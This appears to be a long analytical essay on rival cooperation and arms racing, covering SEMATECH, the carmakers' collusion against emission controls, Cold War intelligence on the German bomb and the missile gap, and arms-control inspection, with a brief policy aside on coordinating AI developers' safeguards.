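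The shorter cycle came a few years after the first roadmap, as one would expect if the roadmap had caused it. However, Intel also faced stronger competition from AMD in those years, and demand for personal computers was booming. There was also no similar chip industry without a roadmap to use as a comparison. The dates suggest that the roadmap followed the industry at least as much as it led it. The 1994 edition projected three years between generations, but companies moved faster. In the 2010s the pace slowed again while the roadmap was still in use, because making circuits smaller had become harder and more expensive. The roadmap probably reduced the time that suppliers spent waiting for each other, but nobody has shown how much of the faster cycle it explains.

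### Why members spent less on research

Irwin and Klenow tested two hypotheses about whether SEMATECH raised or lowered its members' research spending. Under the commitment hypothesis, chipmakers neglect research that would help their rivals as much as themselves. A consortium makes them all pay for it, so spending rises, by at most the 1 per cent of sales that members pay in. Under the sharing hypothesis, companies had been paying separately for the same experiments, and spending falls because a consortium lets them pay once.

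The two economists used accounts from 71 American chip companies between 1970 and 1993, including six SEMATECH members. After 1988, average research spending rose from 10.5 to 11.4 per cent of sales among members, and from 7.4 to 11.3 per cent among non-members. After allowing for each company's age, its past research spending, lasting differences between companies and industry-wide changes, they found that membership lowered research spending by 1.0 to 1.8 per cent of sales compared with non-members. In 1991, a reduction of 1.4 per cent of sales would have been about $300 million, or 9 per cent of what the companies in the sample would otherwise have spent on research.

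In Irwin and Klenow's basic model, suppose 14 equal members each contribute 1 per cent of their sales and the government matches their contributions, giving the consortium a budget equal to 28 per cent of one member's sales. If a member's total research spending, including its dues, falls by 1.4 per cent of sales, it has cut its own research by 2.4 per cent of sales. Each dollar spent at SEMATECH has therefore replaced about 9 cents of research at each member, or $1.20 across all 14. Members paid 50 cents of that dollar, so they saved a net 70 cents, of which 50 cents was the subsidy.

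*SEMATECH Revisited*, a later chapter published by the US National Academies, calls the effect on research spending small and only marginally significant. But the main estimates are at least two and a half times their standard errors, so chance is a less serious problem than the comparison between members and non-members. The estimates rest on six members, which had chosen to join, and SEMATECH may also have changed what non-members spent. When Irwin and Klenow asked all 14 current and past members about the effect on their research budgets, only five replied. Three reported no change, and two said they had spent less because their research had become more efficient.

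Lower spending need not mean slower progress, because if the sharing hypothesis is right, members gained the same knowledge for less money. But spending would also have fallen if members had agreed to compete less hard, and the accounts cannot rule this out because the productivity estimates are too imprecise. Such an agreement is unlikely, since members could do as much research as they liked outside SEMATECH, they faced strong Japanese competitors, and circuit lines kept shrinking.

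### The American smog case

American carmakers also shared research, with the government's encouragement. But in January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association, accusing them of using this cooperation to obstruct pollution control. Time's *Autos cooperation or conspiracy* reported that the alleged delays went back to 1953. The central allegation, according to the history website Pop History Dig, was that the carmakers had agreed not to compete on pollution control.

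The companies had agreed to share patents on pollution-control devices royalty-free. The Justice Department alleged that they had also agreed to introduce new devices only on a common date. Under such an arrangement, a company has little reason to invest in a better device, since its rivals will get the technology free and no company may introduce it first. The arrangement also needs little policing, because any company can inspect a competitor's new car.

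One of the devices was positive crankcase ventilation, which captures gases that leak past an engine's pistons and sends them back to be burned. The Justice Department alleged that the companies could have fitted it to all their 1962 models but agreed to wait until the 1963 models. It also alleged that in 1964 they agreed to tell California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. When the state approved devices from independent manufacturers, the carmakers found that they could meet the requirement a year earlier. If the allegation is true, the independent manufacturers ended that delay by giving the state another option.

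The companies settled through a consent decree, a court order that both sides accept, and paid no fine, so no court tested these claims at trial. The original order dates from 29 October 1969, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982). The order barred the companies from sharing confidential information about emission controls and from conspiring to present a united front to regulators (Environmental Law Reporter, *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc*, 1982).

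Stopping an agreement does not recover the research that companies failed to do while it lasted. Fifteen states, with almost 66 million people between them, therefore asked the Supreme Court to order the carmakers to speed up research until they had a fully effective device or a pollution-free engine (State of Washington, *Plaintiffs’ Brief in Support of Motion for Leave to File Complaint*, 1970). In 1972 the Court declined to hear the case and left it to the lower courts.

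### The German diesel agreement

The European case is better documented because the companies kept notes and later admitted their part. It concerned selective catalytic reduction, a system that sprays a urea solution called AdBlue into diesel exhaust. The solution turns nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs and help form smog, into nitrogen and water.

On 25 June 2009, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group agreed to use small AdBlue tanks that would last 10,000 kilometres, according to the European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji z dnia 8 lipca 2021 r* (2021), the Polish version of the decision's official summary. For most manufacturers, this meant tanks of 8 to 10 litres. Small tanks save weight and space but limit how much AdBlue a car can use between refills. The companies assumed cars would use 0.8 to 1.0 litres per 1,000 kilometres. An engineering test published in 2015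 found that, in real driving, one diesel car needed 2 to 2.5 litres over the same distance to meet Euro 6, the European emission standard that took effect in 2014.

The carmakers knew that using more AdBlue could clean exhaust better than the law required in some driving conditions, but they signalled to each other that they would not try to beat the legal standard. They also told each other the tank sizes, refill ranges and expected AdBlue consumption of individual models. The collusion ended on 1 October 2014, when they confirmed at a meeting that they could not agree on a uniform tank size.

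The companies had less reason to cheat than members of a price cartel, who can win customers with secret discounts. Alé-Chilet, Chen and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Colluding against Environmental Regulation* that each extra litre of tank costs the manufacturer €42, and that buyers would pay €231 to keep the boot space that a tank large enough for compliance would take up. A carmaker that fitted larger tanks than its rivals would therefore have higher costs and a less attractive car. The main reason to fit them was to avoid penalties for breaking the emission rules. The three carmakers could have punished a member that broke the agreement by excluding it from future joint research, but the economists had no data on whether they ever did.

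The economists' model uses the risk of being caught to explain why the companies needed an agreement to do something that saved each of them money. Suppose a carmaker gains 30 by fitting small tanks if its rivals fit large ones, because it wins some of their customers, but only 10 if they all fit small ones. If it decides against fitting small tanks on its own, it must expect penalties of at least 30 for doing so. If it joins an agreement that they will all fit them, it must expect penalties of no more than 10. So the agreement must have lowered its expected penalties by at least 20.

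Coordination could lower the companies' expected penalties in several ways. The damage to one company's reputation may be smaller if its competitors are caught too, and a competitor that is breaking the rules itself is less likely to report anyone. Regulators who compare cars may find nothing unusual about a small tank if all the tanks are small. A government may also hesitate to punish a whole industry that employs many of its citizens. Alé-Chilet and colleagues estimate that coordination lowered the three groups' expected penalties by at least €69 million to €345 million, depending on what the groups would have done without it.

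### How much the diesel agreement held back

The carmakers never fully carried out their plan. The European Commission says their tanks remained much larger than the sizes they had discussed. Rebstock's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers*, which gives BMW's account of the case, says the talks had no influence on the company's products and were meant to encourage oil companies to build refilling stations. BMW designed its tanks well above the agreed size and combined AdBlue with a second cleaning system. It accepted a fine for what it calls "excessive transparency".

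Tanks that were large by the agreement's standard could still be too small to clean the exhaust properly. The average tank in the cars Alé-Chilet and colleagues studied, which included cars from other manufacturers, held about 16 litres. They calculated that it needed to hold about 30 litres to meet Euro 6 on the road. In road tests, such cars emitted nitrogen oxides at three times the legal limit on average, and almost three-quarters exceeded the limit.

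It is harder to know what the companies would have done without the agreement. Relative to fuel consumption, the three groups' tanks were only about 8 per cent smaller than other manufacturers'. In one of the economists' scenarios, the whole industry would have complied if the three had not colluded, because the other manufacturers fitted small tanks only after seeing the three groups do so. In another, the industry would have broken the rules anyway, and collusion only made the three groups' cars somewhat dirtier. The estimated loss to society, after subtracting the benefits to carmakers and their customers, ranges from €1.57 billion to €5.57 billion.

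The average emissions of the three groups' cars fell from 2.8 times the limit to less than 1.5 times after Europe introduced new emission tests from 2017. This suggests that the companies could have made cleaner cars earlier, although the scandal over Volkswagen's cheating on American emission tests, which broke in September 2015, had also put them under pressure.

That scandal probably also helped expose the agreement. Daimler reported it to the Commission in December 2015, less than three months later, and Volkswagen asked for leniency in July 2016. Inspectors did not visit the companies until October 2017. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW €373 million. Daimler escaped a fine of €727 million by confessing first. The fines would have totalled about €2.7 billion without the discounts for confessing, settling and being the first companies punished for this kind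 of cartel. The companies had to pay €875 million, which was less than the lowest estimate of the harm.

The Commission's legal finding was narrower than the economists' findings. The Commission punished the companies for agreeing not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required. CleanTechnica's *European Commission Fines Car Manufacturers €875 Million For Antitrust Violations* reprints a statement in which the competition commissioner, Margrethe Vestager, said the companies had the technology to go beyond the legal requirement. National authorities, not the Commission, were responsible for deciding whether cars met the emission standard. According to BMW, the Commission found no sign that the companies had colluded over software for cheating on tests.

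If the American allegations are true, both agreements held back a protective technology. Carmakers kept competing on price, comfort and performance, which buyers notice, but competed less on equipment that mostly benefits other people. This is the reverse of pacing, because cars kept advancing while the equipment that made them less harmful fell behind.

### Where the competition goes instead

Economists call it semi-collusion when firms cooperate on one thing and compete on another. In *Disadvantageous Semicollusion* (1994), Chaim Fershtman and Neil Gandal showed that it can leave firms worse off than competing on everything would. If firms know they will later share the profits of a high price, each has more reason to fight for a larger share, for example by building more factories.

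Suppose three firms agree on a price that brings in 90 in total and divide it in proportion to their factory capacity, which costs 1 per unit. If each has 10 units, each gets 30. A firm that adds one unit gets almost 32, so it gains nearly 2 for a cost of 1. The other firms have the same incentive, and adding capacity stays profitable until each has 20 units. Each firm still gets 30 but has spent 20 on capacity, most of which it may not need, leaving a profit of 10. If ordinary competition would have left each with a profit of 12, the agreement has made them poorer.

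Norwegian cement makers did something similar. Three companies sold through a common office, which divided the home market according to each company's share of production capacity. The economists Frode Steen and Lars Sørgard studied the market in 1999 and found that the companies' behaviour fitted semi-collusion. The companies built more capacity than Norway needed in order to win larger quotas, and exported the surplus at low prices. They merged in 1968, which ended the contest for quotas.

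This is displacement, and it can also happen when rivals cooperate on technology. Navies, for example, looked for other ways to compete when treaties limited their battleships. The carmakers reversed the usual pattern of semi-collusion by cooperating on a technology, and Alé-Chilet and colleagues know of no evidence that they also fixed prices. Smaller AdBlue tanks also left more boot space, which was another feature the carmakers could compete on.

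SEMATECH's members cooperated on manufacturing methods but still competed on chips. They could have used their savings on research to build factories faster, but Irwin and Klenow found no clear increase in investment. Members' profits rose by 5 to 7 per cent of sales compared with non-members', so the companies may have kept much of the savings as profit. This is weak evidence against displacement, because the companies' accounts don't show whether engineers moved from manufacturing problems to chip design.

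### When a common date speeds things up

The chip roadmap and the alleged agreement among American carmakers both set common dates for introducing new technology. Chip companies tried to beat the roadmap's dates because customers paid more for better chips and any company was free to be early. The carmakers allegedly agreed that none of them would act before their dates. Few drivers would pay much extra for cleaner exhaust, so a carmaker that waited lost few sales.

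The freedom to go further also helps to distinguish useful from harmful cooperation. *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter that the European Commission's competition department sent on the day of the diesel decision, lists forms of cooperation between the carmakers that the department would not act against. The carmakers could standardise the opening of the AdBlue tank, because this made refilling cheaper without making the cleaning less effective. They could set joint quality requirements for parts, because any company could exceed these minimums. They could concentrate their joint research on liquid systems, because each remained free to develop alternatives. They could also discuss how much AdBlue filling stations would need, as long as they shared only anonymous totals. The tank agreement was different because the companies assured each other that they would not go beyond the legal standard.

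An upper limit can still be the right choice when the technology itself is the danger, as in a capability race. Because that limit holds back something customers want, companies will be tempted to break it in a way the carmakers were not. For a protective technology, a minimum is usually better. But if customers don't reward companies for exceeding the minimum, companies may do no more than it requires, and somebody has to keep raising it.

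AI developers sell capability, while much of the benefit of their safety work goes to people other than their customers. If they published a joint timetable for more capable models, it would probably speed up development, as the chip roadmap did. A joint timetable for safeguards could lead each developer to wait until the others had to act, like the carmakers' alleged common date. An independent test could prevent this if it measured how well the safeguards worked in actual use, as Europe's newer emission tests began to do for cars.

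## Better intelligence about a rival: the German bomb and the missile gap

Governments that fear war with each other cannot inspect each other's records or test each other's weapons, so they rely on spies, aircraft and satellites. If fear of a hidden rival drives a race and the rival is weaker than it seems, accurate intelligence should slow the race. But a government that learns it is ahead may press its advantage, or the intelligence may come too late to change much because so many factories, budgets and careers already depend on the race. The United States overestimated a rival's weapons in the 1940s and again in the 1950s, and discovered its mistake both times.

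### The German bomb

Scientists in Nazi Germany first split uranium in 1938, and Werner Heisenberg and other leading physicists were still working there. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, many people believed that Germany might be as much as two years ahead in developing an atomic bomb. This fear helped start the Manhattan Project, the American-led programme that built the first atomic bombs.

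The Germans had decided by the end of 1942 that a bomb project was unlikely to succeed, as the museum's *The Race for the Bomb* explains. They continued their research but never expanded it into an industrial programme. The Allies did not know this. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, ordered an intelligence mission, Alsos, to find out how far the Germans had got. In November 1944 its scientific leader, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, reached Strasbourg, where the Nazis had given university posts to several leading scientists. The scientists refused to talk, but he found many of their papers, according to HistoryNet. Goudsmit concluded that Germany had no bomb and "was not likely to have one in a reasonable time". The Allies confirmed this when they captured the German laboratories and scientists at the end of the war.

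The Americans therefore learned about two years late that Germany had given up on building a bomb. The news would have mattered most in December 1942, when President Roosevelt approved full-scale construction of the American plants. By November 1944 some of those plants were running, and Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September, before Goudsmit reached Strasbourg, that they might use the bomb against Japan.

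Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, had joined the project so that the Allies could deter Hitler from using a bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his 1985 essay, he recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. When Rotblat learned late that year that the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren calls him, in *Retrospective*, the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail.

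It is unclear how many of Rotblat's colleagues knew what he knew. The security service at Los Alamos forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving, so his departure could not start a debate. But he had talked to other scientists earlier, and did so again after the war. None of the reasons they gave for staying depended on what Germany was doing. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some thought it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that most had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

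Even for Rotblat, the news from Germany was not the only reason for leaving. He also wrote that the war in Europe seemed likely to end before the bomb was ready, and a Digital Commonwealth summary of an interview with him gives only this reason. In a recollection quoted in the biography *Joseph Rotblat*, he says he had felt from the beginning that his presence was not really justified, so the intelligence settled a doubt he already had.

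Albert Einstein's regret is the best-known testimony that better information would have made a difference. In 1939 he signed a letter warning Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. He told Newsweek in 1947 that he would have done nothing to help the bomb along if he had known that the Germans would fail. But he said this after the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and nobody could have given him that assurance in 1939, when German research had barely begun. His regret also doesn't show what the government would have done. He had no part in the Manhattan Project, which the United States launched in earnest only after British scientists concluded in 1941 that a bomb was feasible.

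News of Germany's failure also showed that the United States was the only country close to having a bomb, so it could use one without fear of an atomic reply. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, describes a gradual change from building a deterrent to building a first-strike weapon as attention moved from Germany to Japan. This change began before Goudsmit's discovery, so the discovery cannot have caused it. The project's momentum and its new target better explain why the work went on.

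### From a bomber gap to a missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed the Soviet Union was building intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) faster than the United States. This supposed missile gap grew out of an earlier mistake about bombers, as the journalist Fred Kaplan explains in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the controversy.

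At a Moscow air show in July 1955, American observers counted 28 of the new Bison bombers. US Air Force analysts assumed the Soviets had built about twice as many, and the official estimate in 1956 was that they could have 500 long-range bombers within four or five years. CIA economists then studied the bombers' tail numbers and found some ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently making bombers in batches of five, not ten, so it was producing only about half as many as the Air Force had assumed.

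Before this argument was over, the Soviet Union tested an ICBM in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. American analysts dropped their forecast of a large bomber force but, according to Kaplan, essentially kept the number and changed "bombers" to "ICBMs". They estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. The CIA's economists had disproved the bomber forecast but had not changed the belief behind it, that Soviet leaders wanted a force large enough to destroy America's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack.

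The table shows how the forecasts of Soviet ICBM launchers changed. The main estimate for August 1960 is the CIA's preferred figure, because the agencies could not agree on one.

| Date of estimate | Mid-1961, main estimate | Mid-1961, Air Force | Mid-1963, main estimate | Mid-1963, Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **February 1960** | 140–200 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| **August 1960** | 150 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
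| **June 1961** | 50–100 | at least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| **September 1961** | 10–25 | about 50 | 75–125 | about 250 |
| **Actual number** | 4 | 4 | 91 | 91 |

The military services' estimates matched their interests. The Air Force wanted more bombers and missiles and gave the highest figures. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest, predicting about 50 Soviet launchers for mid-1961 in the August 1960 estimate. Their figures were closest to the truth, but few people in the CIA or the Air Force took them seriously, partly because the two services' motive was obvious.

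### Proving that missiles were not there

The United States began flying U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union in 1956. The planes photographed the main missile test centres but missed most of the areas where the Soviets might have deployed missiles. President Eisenhower stopped the flights for 16 months at the height of the missile gap controversy, partly because of Soviet protests. The flights ended permanently after the Soviets shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960.

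The analysts had to prove a negative. They had found no operational launch sites outside the test ranges, but there could be some in places nobody had photographed. A CIA analyst calculated that deploying 500 missiles would take up to 500,000 construction workers, and he saw no sign of such an effort. The Air Force replied that the United States was missing the evidence. Some intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers and land-based missiles, argued that the Soviets were hiding missiles in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

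Corona satellites largely settled the matter. The first successful one, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was boasting about a huge missile force that barely existed. Even before the satellites had covered enough ground, the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) cut its estimate for that summer from 150 launchers to between 50 and 100.

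In September the intelligence agencies issued *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian. By then they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be. They put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers and explained that the first Soviet ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy widely, so Soviet leaders were waiting for a better one. The Air Force still disagreed. The missile gap was in favour of the United States, which had 42 ICBMs in the middle of that year and another 80 long-range missiles on submarines.

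Until then, secrecy had limited the calming effect of the evidence. Eisenhower knew how the bomber gap had vanished and felt secure in resisting calls for a larger build-up, but he could not tell his critics in the Senate about the U-2. Analysts at RAND, whose warnings that American bombers were vulnerable were very influential, received no national estimates after 1958 and relied on Air Force figures. They tested their conclusions against an attack by 150 or 250 Soviet missiles, which they thought was cautiously low, and did not know that some agencies expected only 50. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that Eisenhower had let the country fall behind.

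### Telling the Soviets what the Americans knew

Soon after Kennedy took office in 1961, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, embarrassed the White House by telling reporters what he had learned about the missile gap. By the autumn the government wanted the news to spread. Four days after the September estimate, the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had helped to popularise the idea of a missile gap, reported that the maximum estimate of Soviet ICBMs had fallen from about 200 to well under 50.

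On 21 October McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, gave a speech in Hot Springs, Virginia, that Kennedy had read in advance. Time's *Our Real Strength* printed long extracts. Gilpatric said that after a surprise attack the United States could hit back with at least as much force as the Soviets could use in the attack. In a 1986 interview held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting, he said the government wanted the speech to show the Soviet Union that it would stand firm over access to Berlin, and to persuade European allies to strengthen their non-nuclear forces. He said the speech made his talks with British, Italian and West German ministers easier.

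The speech announced no slowdown. Gilpatric said the government had sped up deliveries of Polaris missile submarines and enlarged production capacity for the Minuteman, a new ICBM, because Soviet forces were likely to improve. Learning that it was ahead made the United States more confident in the Berlin crisis, but it kept building missiles and submarines.

Some officials considered a more dangerous use for the lead, a surprise nuclear attack. The American Prospect (1994) published a record of a meeting on 20 July 1961 at which military and intelligence leaders briefed Kennedy on plans for one. According to the magazine, some of them apparently expected the United States to have enough missile superiority for a successful first strike in late 1963. The meeting took place before the September estimate, so they did not need the lowest figures to think about using an advantage.

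McNamara rejected a force designed for a disarming first strike in his *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy*, which reached the White House in late September. He thought such a force was almost certainly infeasible because it could not destroy submarines at sea. He also argued that it would put the Soviets in a position they would find intolerable and so might provoke an arms race.

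### How many Minutemen?

The same memorandum shows how little the new estimate changed the planned size of the American force. McNamara recommended 900 Minutemen in underground silos and 100 mobile ones by mid-1967, while the Air Force wanted 2,300 in silos and 300 mobile. Together with the Navy's requests, the Air Force's programme would have cost about $10 billion more over five years.

McNamara based his figure mainly on what American missiles and bombers would have to destroy after a Soviet attack. Under his middle assumptions for 1967, his force and the services' larger one would each destroy 79 per cent of the industrial floor space in large Soviet cities. The larger force would destroy 25 per cent of hardened missile sites instead of 7 per cent, but he did not think this was worth the money.

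He put the number of Soviet ICBM launchers at 25 to 50, roughly twice the September estimate. Correcting the figure would hardly have changed his list of targets, since most were not ICBM sites. In December 1963, the Soviets had only about a tenth as many ICBMs as the United States planned to build. That month, the *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson* on the defence budget still discussed a goal of 1,200 Minutemen by 1969. The United States eventually stopped at 1,000.

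Gilpatric remembered the figure of 1,000 Minuteman missiles as the result of a bargaining struggle. The Air Force first spoke of several thousand and then asked for money for 2,000, determined not to fall behind the Navy, which already had Polaris. When the labour secretary, Arthur Goldberg, visited missile sites to settle some strikes, Air Force officers persuaded him to argue their case to Kennedy. Much of the competition behind the build-up was therefore between American services, and satellite photographs of the Soviet Union could not end it.

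Intelligence did help to restrain the build-up in another way. McNamara wrote that he was confident the United States would find out in time to respond if the Soviets built far more missiles than expected. He therefore proposed enough factory capacity to make more than 60 Minutemen a month, but not the extra missiles themselves. New missiles would take about 26 months to deploy, so without early warning the case for building them at once would have been stronger.

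### Did exposing Soviet weakness lead to the Cuban missile crisis?

In 1962 the Soviet Union secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, which brought it close to war with the United States that October. Historians disagree about whether the Americans had helped cause the crisis by exposing Soviet weakness.

Khrushchev had always known how few ICBMs he had, but from autumn 1961 he could no longer bluff about them. According to a letter from a writer at Columbia University, held by the National Library of Medicine, the speech would have made a Soviet intelligence officer frantic, and the United States reinforced it with detailed briefings to NATO governments, some of which it knew Soviet agents had penetrated. The Soviets would not have many of their new ICBMs until late 1962 at the earliest, but they had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles that could reach Europe. Missiles of that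 kind could reach the United States from Cuba, so they offered a quick way to narrow the gap.

A summary by JFK: The Last Speech, which draws on a history by Serhii Plokhy, supports this explanation. According to the summary, Khrushchev was bluffing while he tried to change the balance of power, and the Cuban missiles became part of a risky policy he had announced to Soviet leaders in January 1962. In his memoirs, Khrushchev also mentions the balance of power but gives more weight to protecting Cuba. His decision fits the race models in which a hostile laggard gambles if it has some chance of catching up.

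In *Blundering on the brink*, Radchenko and Zubok use newly released Soviet documents and instead emphasize Khrushchev's resentment of American assertiveness in Europe and his fear that Kennedy would invade Cuba. They describe a badly planned gamble, not a calculated strategic move. For example, Khrushchev believed that palm trees would hide the missiles, and apparently never heard that his officers had found the trees far too sparse. His fear of invasion was reasonable, since the United States had backed a failed one at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, months before the September estimate.

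These explanations are compatible. If the Americans had still believed his boasts, Khrushchev would still have feared for Cuba, but he would have had less need to repair the nuclear balance in a hurry. Exposing the boasts probably contributed to his decision to take the risk, although the evidence for this is mostly timing and motive. Any harm came more from publicizing the intelligence than from having it. The American government could have used the satellite photographs to plan its own forces without humiliating Khrushchev, but it would have had more trouble reassuring its allies and deterring him over Berlin.

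According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, the false belief in a missile gap also increased tension and contributed to the deployment of American missiles in Europe. The missiles in Turkey were among Khrushchev's grievances, and Kennedy secretly agreed to remove them as part of the deal that ended the Cuban Missile Crisis.

### Would worse intelligence have meant more missiles?

McNamara wrote that the United States had "no intention" of letting the Soviet Union seriously outnumber it in ICBMs. His plan would have given the United States about 850 ICBMs in mid-1964, enough to match even the Air Force's forecast of Soviet strength. But the Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have 1,450 launchers by mid-1966, when McNamara planned to have 1,140. If he had believed the Air Force, he would have needed about 300 more to keep level. He would also have found it harder to resist pressure to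 grant the Air Force's full request for 2,000 Minutemen by that date.

The earlier scare also suggests that worse intelligence in 1961 would probably have produced a larger force. After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen programmes for long-range attack at once, as Bird and Bird note. But there is little evidence that better intelligence made the force smaller than the one already planned. In the German case, worse information could hardly have increased the effort, because the Manhattan Project already had very high priority.

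In a speech in San Francisco in September 1967, McNamara said the United States had built a larger arsenal than it would have needed if it had known more about Soviet plans. Satellites could count launchers, but they could not reveal decisions that Soviet leaders had not yet made. As McNamara had told Kennedy in 1961, some of those decisions would depend on what the United States did. To plan for fewer missiles, each side needed some assurance about what the other would build next. A treaty could provide that assurance if satellites or inspectors could check compliance.

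## Arms treaties and inspection: battleships, missiles and germ weapons

An inspector who checks whether a country is keeping an arms treaty may also learn how to defeat that country in a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main obstacle to limiting weapons. Governments spent about 2.2 per cent of the world's economic output on their armed forces in 2016, and rivals could often stay as evenly matched for less money if they all limited their weapons. The usual explanation for their failure to do so is fear of secret cheating. Since inspectors could ease that fear, Coe and Vaynman ask why countries so often refuse to let them in.

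### Seeing enough but not too much

In the model, country B can build weapons in secret, and country A wants to prevent this. In each period, A offers B a division of whatever they are disputing, and B decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to invest in weapons. If the investment succeeds, B would do better in a war, so A has to offer it more. A can try to prevent this by attacking or by building up its own forces, but both use up resources. Under a deal, B stays unarmed, A offers better terms in return, and they share the resources saved.

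For the deal to work, A must be likely enough to catch B cheating that B has no reason to try. But A must not learn so much about B's defences that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how these conditions can conflict. Suppose B has ten factories and could make a banned weapon in any one of them. B gains 6 if it cheats successfully and loses 14 if A catches it. If A inspects three factories at random, it has a 30 per cent chance of catching B, just enough to reduce B's expected gain from cheating to zero. But suppose A also learns military secrets worth 2 on each visit, and the deal is worth only 5 to A. After three visits, A has secrets worth 6 and would rather use them than keep the deal. B can therefore safely allow only two visits, which is one fewer than A needs to deter cheating.

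If a better method of inspection halves what A learns from each visit, B can allow up to five visits, and a deal becomes possible. It becomes impossible again if the weapon is so powerful that successful cheating is worth 21, because A then needs six visits. But if inspections revealed no secrets, B could let inspectors into every factory, and a deal would be possible however tempting it was to cheat. Coe and Vaynman prove a general version of this result, so distrust alone cannot explain why rivals fail to agree. The proof assumes that inspections cost little compared with an arms race, that false alarms are rare and that A will respond when it catches B.

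Sometimes A can see enough with spies and satellites that B doesn't have to let inspectors in. The model therefore predicts treaties without inspectors for weapons that are easy to monitor from outside, treaties with inspectors for weapons they can check without learning much else, and no treaties for the rest.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is one of the paper's examples of failure. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. They wanted to visit Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the security office that hid the programmes. That office also protected Saddam. The CIA had placed agents on earlier inspection teams and was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Saddam planned to restart the programmes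 once sanctions ended, so his personal safety was probably not his only reason for obstructing inspectors.

The main reply to Coe and Vaynman is that politics matters more than inspection. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, argues that both sides must want a deal before its technical details matter. It took the Cuban missile crisis to persuade the superpowers that they needed limits, and a government that seems eager for a treaty may face demands for concessions elsewhere. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research organisation sceptical of arms control, goes further and doubts that hostile governments will ever limit weapons they consider essential to their aims.

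Coe and Vaynman can answer part of this, because the countries in their model are already enemies and rely on monitoring instead of trust. But the model doesn't explain why leaders start seeking a deal when they do. Vaynman takes up that question in a later book, *Enemies in Agreement*. She counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. She argues that political upheaval in one country can make its rival less sure that the country intends to cheat, and that a deal with strict inspection then becomes worth the risk.

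### The Washington Naval Treaty

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan all planned to build large new battleships. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that they stop building them and scrap many of their existing ones. The treaty they signed with France and Italy in February 1922 limited capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster, more lightly armoured battlecruisers. Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3.

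Japan had asked for 3.5 instead of 3, a difference of 52,500 tons, or one and a half of the largest battleships the treaty allowed. But an American codebreaking bureau under Herbert Yardley had deciphered telegrams in which the Japanese government told its delegates the lowest ratio they could accept, so the Americans knew they could hold out for 3. The bureau deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months, according to the U.S. Army.

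Naval officers on both sides thought the difference might decide a war. But the NSA's *United States Cryptologic History* points out that the ratio might have been the same without Yardley, because Britain also insisted on it and the New York Times had guessed Japan's limit. Two later conferences also suggest that codebreaking matters less than what the parties want. In 1927 Britain was reading the main American and Japanese codes, but talks in Geneva still collapsed because the three countries had incompatible demands. In 1930 Britain read the messages of every foreign delegation in London, yet it accepted many American demands because the prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, cared more about disarmament than about British naval strength. Knowing a rival's lowest acceptable offer helps a government get better terms, but it cannot produce a deal when no terms are acceptable to both sides.

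The treaty had no inspectors and hardly needed them. As Coe and Vaynman explain, a battleship took years to build in an open dockyard, so spies and newspapers would expose a breach in time for the other countries to respond. A breach involving aircraft would have been harder to catch in time, because a factory could switch quickly from civilian to military planes. Inspectors could have checked the factories, but the British Admiralty feared that inspections would also reveal how low its stocks of war material had fallen. The conferences produced no limits on air or land forces.

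The treaty let navies build any number of cruisers, as long as each was no more than 10,000 tons and had guns no larger than 8 inches. The table compares each country's new heavy cruisers with the capital ships it scrapped or cancelled, as counted in the encyclopaedia entry *Washington Naval Treaty*.

| | Capital ships scrapped or cancelled | Heavy cruisers begun by the end of 1928 |
|---|---|---|
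| **United States** | 30 | 8 |
| **Britain and its empire** | 23 | 15 |
| **Japan** | 17 | 12 |

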